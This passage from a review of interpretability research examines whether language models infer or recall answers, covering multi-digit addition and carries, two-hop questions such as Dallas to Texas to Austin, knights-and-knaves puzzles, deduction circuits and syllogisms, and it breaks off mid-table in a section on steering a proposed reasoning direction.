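An estimate within 5 is enough for 36 + 59, but estimating the sum of two ten-digit numbers that precisely would be very hard. Working on one column at a time avoids this problem.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found signs that models process each digit separately even when they represent a three-digit number as one token. They identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one test, a model was computing 347 + 231 = 578. When the researchers replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The figures for the 70B model were lower, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

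Baeumel and colleagues argue that the models follow a structured process rather than relying only on heuristics. However, their main tests left out sums with carries, so the digits in one column never affected the result in another.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied carries directly. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model that writes numbers one digit at a time, 10,000 problems that each involved adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes from left to right, so it has to allow for each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. For each digit, the researchers defined a quantity that they call the carry potential:

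Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the hundreds digit of the correct answer, 651.

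Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with a small random error and then rounds down. An error with a standard deviation of about 0.05 best fits their data. An error that small doesn't change the digit when Φ is 1.51. But in 133 + 133 + 133, Φ for the hundreds digit is 0.99, so the error would push the estimate past 1 about 42% of the time, and the model would write 4 instead of 3. The model's actual mistakes clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and the proposed formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

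The researchers also used probes to read the column total and the carry potential from the model's last layer, and calculated each digit from them with 86.7% accuracy. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry was the main source of error. Steering the activations towards a higher or lower carry changed the digit as expected, and a smaller push was enough when Φ was near a whole number. But all this evidence comes from the end of the model and doesn't show where or how the model calculates the carry.

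According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models look only one digit ahead when they judge whether to carry. The two explanations are fairly similar, because when three numbers are added, the third column to the right can add at most 0.027 to Φ. That is less than the typical error, so a model with this much noise would hardly benefit from looking that far.

The model makes these mistakes more often when Φ is near a whole number, which is a sign that it calculates its answers. If it had stored them, there would be no obvious reason for this pattern.

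### Can a complete set of heuristics be inference?

Nikankin and colleagues place the models' method between a robust algorithm and memorisation, because the model has memorised each rule. Many of the rules apply only to a limited range, which is one reason to deny that the method is inference. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180, for example, doesn't help when the answer is 15,158. The school method, by contrast, needs only a table of digit sums and a rule for carrying, which work for numbers of any length. A set of rules may cover every case researchers test and still fail on slightly larger numbers.

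The main counterargument is that the rules produce intermediate results, which the model then uses. The model has to work out from the question that the sum "ends in 5" and is "near 92". Replacing one of these results can change the answer predictably, as when 1995 became 1998. The table of digit pairs also covers far more than the sums the model has seen, since the entry for 6 and 9 works for 36 + 59, the year of a journal and an observation time.

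A method of addition can be inference even if it sometimes gives wrong answers, since people who carry digits also make mistakes. It matters more whether the answer depends on intermediate results and whether the method works on new cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 does well on both criteria, even though that sum may well have been in its training data. It seems reasonable to call the method inference for numbers where its estimate is precise enough.

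Some of the rules a model uses for arithmetic are shortcuts rather than steps in an inference. When a model answers 87 − 87, neurons that respond when the two numbers are identical can favour 0 without using the size or digits of either number. The same model may still work out 87 − 59 through intermediate results.

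## Questions that need two facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would normally reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers call this a *two-hop* question and call the linking item, Texas, the *bridge entity*. Such questions are useful, as sums are, because they have an intermediate result that researchers can name in advance and then look for inside the model.

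If the model infers the capital of the state containing Dallas, it should form an internal representation of Texas, and its answer should depend on that representation. If it uses a shortcut, "Dallas" and "capital" should lead directly to "Austin", perhaps because the two cities often appear together in the training text. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also raises the possibility that a model treats a phrase like "the capital of the state containing" as one relation that links cities directly to capitals. That would work for many cities, but it wouldn't require a representation of Texas either.

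### Replacing Texas with California

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. These and the Texas features together lead to "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to "Austin", so the two-step route and the shortcut were both active.

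The graph describes an approximate copy of the model, so the researchers tested it on the original model by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something else.

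The model therefore seems to handle the place and the kind of answer separately. But a route through Texas and a direct route to the answer would both start at Dallas, so suppressing Dallas should change the answer in either case.

Swapping features is much more informative. The researchers gave the model the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which California features were active. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not produce that answer. Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

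The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which may push the model away from Austin harder than removing Texas would. That could override a shortcut that normally contributes much of the answer. Their published cases are also a biased sample, drawn from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method works well. The Dallas example shows that the two-step route exists, but not how often models use it.

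### How often models take both steps

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps in Llama 2, an earlier family of Meta models. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the step from song to singer, they changed another song title, such as "Thriller", to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether Stevie Wonder's name became more probable inside the model. At the best layer, this kind of change had the expected effect for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

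To test for the step from singer to mother, the researchers adjusted the activations slightly to make the singer's name more probable, then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the larger model did no better. Both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance.

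The results varied widely with the type of fact. For prompts about the president of the country with a particular national anthem, the second test succeeded 82% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. In the largest model, there was strong evidence of both steps for 12 of the 52 types and almost none for some others.

These percentages are hard to interpret as rates of inference. The second test measures only the direction of a very small change, so a prompt counts as a success even if the singer's name has hardly any influence on the answer. But Yang and colleagues examined one layer at a time, so they may also have missed steps that span several.

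A model may also have read the answer to the whole question in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, cite later work by Yang and others suggesting that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of the success on such questions. They add that this data is too vast to search well enough to be sure.

### Bridge entities that the model does not use

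In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. They tested each model on versions of the question with parts deleted. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", these were "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they discarded the question for that model.

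They then took the activation at the word "Imagine" and copied it into an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the activation must have contained information about him. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with ones that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately:

| Model | Bridge entity found, right answers | Bridge entity found, wrong answers |
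|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% |

A detector for John Lennon would therefore be a poor way to tell whether the model had combined the facts. In three of the six models, it would have found the bridge entity about as often when the model failed as when it succeeded.

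Biran and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity often appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer have the fact the model needs next. In four of the six models, it appeared later on average when the answer was wrong. To test this, they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance to process them. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. The 66% is an upper limit, because they tried many combinations and needed to know the right answer to pick the one that worked.

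The clearest example of a bridge entity that is present but unused comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues' *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included all the single facts and many of the two-step conclusions that follow from them. They then tested the network on conclusions they had left out.

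After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training data right but at most 9.2% of the new conclusions. It took about 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of the new ones right, so this is another case of grokking.

The logit lens showed the bridge entity at layer 5 throughout this period, as a probe would have. To test whether the network used it, the researchers replaced the activation there with one from a question with a different bridge entity. This rarely changed the answer before grokking, but did so much more often as grokking went on. The network had apparently memorised the two-step conclusions first and learned to use the bridge entity only later.

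*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) complicates this account. It studied a transformer that shares weights between layers and found that, on familiar kinds of data, the network followed the same path before and after grokking. It concludes that grokking and learning a general circuit can each happen without the other.

### Why a swap is better evidence

Texas may be detectable inside a model only because Dallas activates Texas features in any text about the city, including questions unrelated to states. Erasing the Texas features is a better test than detecting them, but it isn't decisive, because erasing Drew harmed even memorised answers in the experiment on Adam's mentor.

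If the model uses Texas to reach its answer, swapping Texas for California should produce one particular wrong answer, "Sacramento", out of many possible ones. If Texas were only a by-product, the model should still output "Austin" after the swap, and if the swap merely damaged the model, there would be no particular reason to expect "Sacramento".

The answer depended on both a place and a relation, and changing either one changed the answer in a sensible way. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model stopped naming capitals. This is evidence that the California features don't simply promote "Sacramento" in any context, without a second step.

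### Where learned composition fails

The network that Wang and colleagues trained memorized individual facts but never learned to combine those that had appeared only separately in training. Its accuracy on questions that needed two such facts stayed at zero even after two million training steps.

This is probably because of where the network stores facts. Its lower layers look up the bridge entity and its upper layers look up what follows from it, so any fact used in the second step must also be stored in the upper layers. Storing that second copy doesn't reduce the training loss if no training example uses the fact in the second step. The network does infer, in the sense that it reaches conclusions absent from its training data, but only with facts that it combined with others during training.

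Balesni and colleagues found a similar limit in much larger models. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents. To demonstrate the task, they also trained the models on two-step questions about 450 other families. The models could recall the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

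The researchers tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B. The first was to train the marriages into its lower layers and the birthplaces into layers above them, so that the facts were in the right order, but the model still failed. If order had been the only problem, about half of the questions should have worked by luck even without this remedy. The second was to train the model to make the spouse's name readable at layer 10, but it learned to do this only for the training questions.

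Llama 3 8B did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The improvement from a shared training document is weak evidence of inference, because the model can learn to associate Russ and Showing directly from a document that mentions both.

The most convincing success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, and relied on the model already knowing who had created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of two-step questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It knew almost all of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have answered roughly three times as many questions correctly if it had always combined the facts it knew.

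Some of the invented facts may still allow a shortcut. For example, one is that Nadia Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But her name doesn't help the model guess that her favourite programming language is Scala, and no training document could have linked her to Scala's creator. It is hard to see how the model could reliably answer who created her favourite language without combining the facts.

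Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact makes such a difference. They suspect that a model trained on "Russ is married to Hay" learns to represent Hay in a form that suits writing the name but may not suit looking up other facts about Hay. That would be another reason why a model may be unable to use a readable bridge entity.

### Results from 2026

More recent models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + (atomic number of Technetium))?" The pairings are odd enough that the combined question is unlikely to have been in the training data, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer without any written reasoning:

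| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The prompts used to get the figures for Opus 4 and Gemini also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. This meaningless text raised Gemini's score on two-fact questions from 46% to 60%, probably because the extra tokens let the model do more computation. Users can't turn off reasoning in Gemini's interface, and Greenblatt acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning.

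In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested two newer OpenAI models on 24 prompts and estimates that GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five steps and GPT-5.6 Sol two or three. In one group of questions, the model had to count the letters in the surname of the inventor an airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right when the question said that the airport served Belgrade. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube, to 62% when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

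These results are fairly good behavioural evidence that Astra works through the steps, though Subramani didn't examine its activations. Few international airports are named after inventors, so a model could perhaps guess the surname without using the geography, but then the longer versions shouldn't have been so much harder. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop in performance probably came from the extra step rather than missing knowledge.

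Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this gives it several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. If so, looping would do automatically what Biran and colleagues did manually by copying activations back to earlier layers, and the model wouldn't need a second copy of each fact. Nobody has yet shown that this explains Astra's results.

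Smaller models still do poorly on these questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required combining two of these. Even models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Ordinary transformers of that size reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

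### Separate parts for recall and inference

If models sometimes retrieve and sometimes infer, different parts of the network might do each job. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report such a division in Qwen and Llama models in the abstract of *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. Disabling "recall circuits" reportedly reduced accuracy on factual questions by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling "reasoning circuits" impaired multi-step inference by a comparable amount.

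The rest of the October 2025 paper doesn't support these claims. It reports experiments on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and has no Llama results. The conclusion calls the ablation tests "inconclusive", and the section on future work lists ablation among the experiments still to do. The experiments used 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop would mean only four or five more wrong answers.

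Fartale and colleagues did find that the model's activations differed between the two kinds of question. They classified 15 of its 28 layers as specialised for recall, three as specialised for reasoning and the other ten as mixed. They also found consistent differences in 583 of its 784 attention heads and in about 31% of its MLP neurons.

Differences between the two sets of questions could easily explain this. A typical recall question was "What is the capital of France?" A typical reasoning question stated that Paris is France's capital and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. The second is longer, begins with "If" and asks for a continent instead of a capital. A longer question gives each attention head more tokens to spread its attention over, which affects several of the measures in the study. The researchers found the same results when they repeated the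 analysis on subsets of the questions, but they would also have found them if the wording were the cause.

The reasoning question also contains its own answer, "Europe", so the model could copy the word without combining any facts. At best, the study compares recalling a fact with using facts from the prompt. It doesn't isolate the process of going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, in which the model has to retrieve one fact and use it to retrieve another.

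For a fairer comparison, researchers could teach one copy of a model that Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala, and teach another copy only that Martin Odersky created her favourite language. They could then ask both copies who created Nadia's favourite language, while replacing each copy's internal representation of Scala with that of Python. A copy that infers the answer should name Python's creator, while a copy that retrieves it should still name Martin Odersky.

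## Logic puzzles and formal deduction

In a knights and knaves puzzle, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver works out who is which from what they say. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a model needs to know geography to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A computer can also generate new puzzles and check the answers, so researchers can train a model on some puzzles and test it on others.

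### Changing one statement

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two people. Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one.

Jacob's statement is enough to identify Oliver. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so he and Oliver are different types, and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, which makes Jacob a knave.

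Suppose Oliver instead says that he and Jacob are both knights. Jacob's statement still shows that Oliver is truthful, so this time Jacob is a knight. The puzzle looks almost the same, but a model that has memorised the original answer will get it wrong.

Xie and colleagues use such changes to calculate a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. Consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after they are changed slightly. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 50 of those 80 after the change, its accuracy is 0.8, its consistency is 0.625, and its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.3.

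A model that reasons carelessly would also get a positive score. If it had a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, changed or not, it would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorised anything. But such random errors can't push the score above 0.25 if the changed puzzles are equally hard. The measured scores were about 0.5 on eight-person puzzles used for training, and memorisation explains those scores much better than careless reasoning does.

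A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, though. In the example, a model that simply believed whatever Oliver said would get both versions right.

### Memorising and learning together

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on puzzles with two to eight people. They trained separately for each number of people, using up to 1,000 puzzles. They trained some models on the answers alone and others on worked solutions as well. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles with three or five people.

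The models also improved on puzzles they had not seen, including ones with more or fewer people than those in training. In a larger experiment, GPT-4o mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working. It then solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none, while guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny share of them.

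The models' consistency on the training puzzles and their memorisation score both rose over time. This was possible because the models were solving more puzzles overall. Memorisation and general ability therefore grew together, without the long delay between them seen in grokking.

Llama improved even when every training answer was at least partly wrong. The researchers suggest that it learned from the correct parts, but it may also have learned how to lay out its answers. GPT-4o mini improved when half of the answers were right, but not when all of them were wrong.

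Accuracy fell to nearly zero when a puzzle reversed the usual roles, stating that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The models apparently still treated knights as truthful, as they had been in every training puzzle. So a model may work out a solution step by step and still take one of its premises from memory.

### Detecting memorised solutions

Xie and colleagues also looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama. They trained probes to distinguish true statements about a puzzle, such as "Oliver is a knight", from false ones. In the fine-tuned model, the probes were almost perfect around layer 14 or 15, while in the original model they usually stayed below 90%.

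However, the researchers measured each probe's accuracy on the same 400 statements they used to train it. A probe that reads thousands of activation values can fit 400 examples even without a real pattern, so only the difference between the two models is informative. They also didn't test whether the model uses this information to answer.

Their other experiment comes closer to detecting memorisation. They took the training puzzles that a model had solved and labelled each one "reasoning" if the model also solved a changed version, and "memorization" if it didn't, then trained classifiers to predict the label. For three-person puzzles, classifiers using Llama's activations reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.627 for those using simple text features such as word counts and length.

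The advantage of looking inside the model was therefore small, and it may be even smaller than it seems, because 0.70 is the result for the best layer and the test used at most 200 puzzles. For GPT-4o mini trained on worked solutions, the text features alone reached 0.787. Length was one of the useful features, so the classifiers may partly have learned which puzzles are hard. The labels are also unreliable, since a model that reasons but makes one mistake on the changed puzzle is labelled as having memorised the original.

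A few months later, *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the same memorisation score to compare two ways of training a Qwen model with seven billion weights. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions raised the score quickly but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers without showing it a solution, raised accuracy much more and hardly changed the score. After training this way on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people, the model solved 67% of eight-person puzzles, up from 1%. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 83% without this training. These results suggest that how much a model memorises depends a lot on the training method, but they are based only on the models' answers.

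### Finding a rule and applying it

Researchers have used much simpler problems to follow a deduction inside a model. *A Implies B* (2024) gave models two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. After seeing a few worked examples, the models had to say whether C is true and write a short proof, which should begin with A, the fact that makes C true. Because the letters are arbitrary, a model is very unlikely to have stored the answer.

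The study found 13 important attention heads in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which fall into four groups. One group finds the rule the question is about, and another moves that information to the position where the model writes its answer. A third group picks out the relevant facts, and the last picks the letter to write.

To test whether these heads were sufficient, the researchers ran the model on the question about C but fixed all its other heads at their activations for a question about E, where the proof should begin with D. They measured how strongly the model favoured A over D, with its normal preference set to 1:

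| Heads that ran normally | Preference for the right letter |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-finding heads | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |

The 13 heads almost fully restored the right answer, but only when all four groups were included. Another test swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer. The researchers then patched in the activations that determine where each head attends. The preference for the right letter fell most when they patched the rule-finding heads, as expected if those heads locate the rule by its position.

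This is good evidence of inference, because the model has to identify a rule before it can choose a fact, and changing the intermediate result changes the answer as predicted. But the logic is very simple. With "or", the model only needs to find the right rule and pick a letter given as true in the facts. The study tested Gemma-2-9B and the similar-sized Mistral-7B only on "or". It also tested the larger Gemma-2-27B on "and", and that model had extra heads that respond to those two words.

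All three large models had the same four groups, but small three-layer networks that the researchers trained on this task divided the work less clearly. The small networks were still almost always right, while the large models wrote correct proofs only 70% to 86% of the time. A network can therefore solve the problem without a clear division of labour.

### More rules and longer proofs

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied 11 logical rules in four newer models. The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. A typical problem gave the values of A and B, defined C as "not A or not B", and asked for C. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts,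 so it doesn't just follow the order of the text.

The evidence for specialised heads was much clearer in some models than in others. Removing the most important heads from Qwen3-14B reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, about the same as guessing, while removing random heads outside these groups did not reduce it. In Mistral-7B, removing random heads also reduced accuracy a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing any of the groups had much the same effect.

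Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems that a model got right both before and after they changed a fact. Llama and Mistral got both right in 35% to 40% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so some of their apparently successful deductions were probably lucky guesses.

*A Implies B* left longer chains of deduction for future work. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examined proofs that models write out over many steps. At each step, the model must choose a fact, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. For each decision, the researchers found a set of about 3% of the model's heads with a large effect on it. Copying these heads' activations from a normal run into a run on an altered problem restored nearly all of the original preference for a fact or a rule, and roughly 60% to 85%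 of the preference about when to stop adding facts. The pattern was similar across five models and three styles of proof.

They then removed the top heads for all three decisions, again about 3% of the total. The models got almost every step wrong on the researchers' own problems, and the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 fell to around chance on two standard logic tests. Removing random heads from the same layers did much less damage. The models still wrote proofs in the right format, but the steps no longer made sense, so a proof's format is poor evidence that a model reasoned its way through it.

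Removing these heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so they aren't specific to logic. Many of them probably help the model read information from the prompt, which almost any task requires. Nguyen and colleagues removed the heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the task.

A model that writes out a long proof can repeat the same short process for each line, using what it has already written. The study doesn't show that a model could complete the whole proof without writing out the steps.

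### Syllogisms and repeated words

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) prompted GPT-2 Medium with syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted the answer as right if the model gave C a higher score than B.

According to this explanation, early attention heads first push the model to repeat "All A are B". Other heads detect that B appears in both premises, and a later head uses that information to suppress B. Further heads carry C to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the most likely answer.

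To find these heads, the researchers replaced the second B with an unrelated letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and patched in activations from the original prompt. Removing the heads they found reduced the preference for C, and keeping only those heads fully restored it. The same heads also worked when the prompts used numbers instead of letters or the wording "Each A is B".

The circuit clearly has a causal role, but it may have little to do with logical validity. "All A are B" is one of the premises, so it is as valid a conclusion as "All A are C", and a model that chooses C over B is avoiding repetition. If the premises were "All A are B" and "All C are B", only B would be valid, but suppressing the repeated term might still favour C. Kim and colleagues tested only valid syllogisms, in 15 forms, so they can't rule out that the circuit just suppresses repeated terms.

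The results for those 15 forms also suggest that the model lacks a general method. It answered 84% of questions correctly on the easiest form but only 4% on one with a negative statement, where choosing at random between the two terms would give 50%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which the model reached at least 60% accuracy.

The researchers found a compatible pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia-1B. In two small Qwen models, they found a variant that suppresses the repeated term at a different position. But Pythia-1B got only 30% of the letter syllogisms right, so finding the pattern in a model doesn't mean the model can solve the problem.

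### When the conclusion is false

Whether an argument is valid depends only on its form. The argument "all pilots are people, and all people are blond, so all pilots are blond" is valid even though its conclusion is false. The circuit from the letter syllogisms was still necessary for arguments like this one, but keeping only its heads no longer restored GPT-2's normal performance. Keeping only these heads worked much better when the premises were true. Other heads, which may carry knowledge about the world, seem to affect the answer too.

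Kim and colleagues also replaced the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", which should not affect whether "blond" is a better answer than "people". The change had almost no effect on average when the argument used letters, but with real words it reduced the model's preference for the right answer, though the size of the effect varied widely.

Larger models have a similar problem when they judge whether an argument is valid. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested Qwen2.5-32B on syllogisms about familiar categories. One valid argument with a false conclusion was that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. Without written reasoning, the model was right this often:

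| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The model seems to use the truth of the conclusion as a heuristic for validity. The two gaps in the table average about 35 percentage points. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, that average fell to about 10 points, and in the newer Qwen3-14B it fell from 21 to 1.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause in the activations. They subtracted the average activations for "invalid" answers from those for "valid" ones, and did the same for statements the model judged false or true. The resulting validity and truth vectors were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Vectors for two unrelated yes-or-no tasks were much less similar to the validity vector. Steering with the truth vector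 also changed the model's judgements of validity, and steering with the validity vector changed its judgements of truth.

This is causal evidence that the two judgements share part of their representation. However, steering worked only in the late layers, and the researchers took the vectors from just before the model gave its answer, so the overlap may partly reflect the similar meanings of the words "valid" and "true" rather than how the model assessed the argument. The overlap also does not reliably show whether a particular answer rests on belief, because Bertolazzi and colleagues found about as much of it when written reasoning had removed most of the bias.

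Another use of such vectors is to reduce the bias, as described in the title of a related paper, *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025). Bertolazzi and colleagues tried this by adding the average difference between the model's activations on the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 7, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was true.

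## A single direction said to separate reasoning from recall

The vectors for truth and validity apply to one narrow task. Hong and colleagues propose a much more general direction in the residual stream. They report that a model's activations lie further one way along it when the model reasons and further the other way when it recalls, across subjects, languages and question formats. If this is right, a single number, available before the model has written anything, would show whether it is about to reason or recall.

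However, the two kinds of question also differ in wording, so the number may show only what kind of question the model is facing.

### Computing the direction

Hong and colleagues studied open models with seven to nine billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. Their reasoning questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, its multilingual version MGSM, and part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from physics to law. Their memory questions came from PopQA, which asks for simple facts about named people and things, the humanities part of the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the rest of MMLU-Pro.

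At each layer, the direction r is the average residual stream activation for the reasoning questions minus the average for the memory questions. These activations come from the last token of each question, just before the model starts its answer. Steering changes an activation h to h + αr, and ablation changes it to h − (r̂·h)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The number r̂·h is the activation's *projection*, which measures how far it lies towards the reasoning side.

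For example, suppose an activation had only two values instead of thousands. If the activations average (5, 1) on the reasoning questions and (1, 3) on the memory questions, then r is the difference, (4, −2). Adding half of r to an activation of (6, 2) gives (8, 1). Ablating r from (6, 2) gives (2, 4), whose projection onto r is zero.

In the middle layers, most reasoning questions had positive values along r and most memory questions had negative ones. This was true of all eight models, which were the base and chat versions of four model families. In three of the families, the two versions gave very similar results, which suggests that the direction forms before a model learns to follow instructions.

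The difference between two averages is always a single vector, so the method would produce one direction per layer however many properties distinguished the two sets of questions. The "single direction" in the paper's title therefore follows from the method. If the reasoning questions were longer, contained more digits and were more often about science, r would combine all three differences.

### Reasoning scores that reward numbers

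MMLU-Pro contains both kinds of question, so Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score each one from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning. They put questions that scored above 0.5 in the reasoning set. Ordering the questions by score gave a similar result to ordering them by projection, with a rank correlation (1 means identical orderings) of 0.840 for Llama and 0.752 for Mistral.

The instructions to GPT-4o introduced a new confound into what could have been the best part of the evidence, since all the questions in MMLU-Pro have the same format. GPT-4o was to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages, 0.3 for each step of calculation and 0.2 for unit conversions. It was to score "the inference of humanities knowledge" at 0, the same as factual recall. One worked example was a legal question that the instructions described as requiring multi-step reasoning, but its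 score was only 0.35.

A direction that detected digits and scientific vocabulary would therefore correlate with these scores even if it were unrelated to reasoning. It would be fairer to calculate the correlation only for questions without numbers, using scores that don't depend on the subject.

Hong and colleagues also found that programming problems lie near the boundary between the two groups, which they take as a sign that programming needs both reasoning and memory. That may be right, but programming problems also look different from both word problems and trivia, so a direction that tracked wording could also put them in the middle.

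### Steering without a random control

For their main steering test, Hong and colleagues added αr at one layer, at every token of the question. They chose positive values of α for the reasoning datasets and negative ones for the memory datasets, and picked the size that worked best on separate validation questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering:

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
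|---|---|---|---|---|
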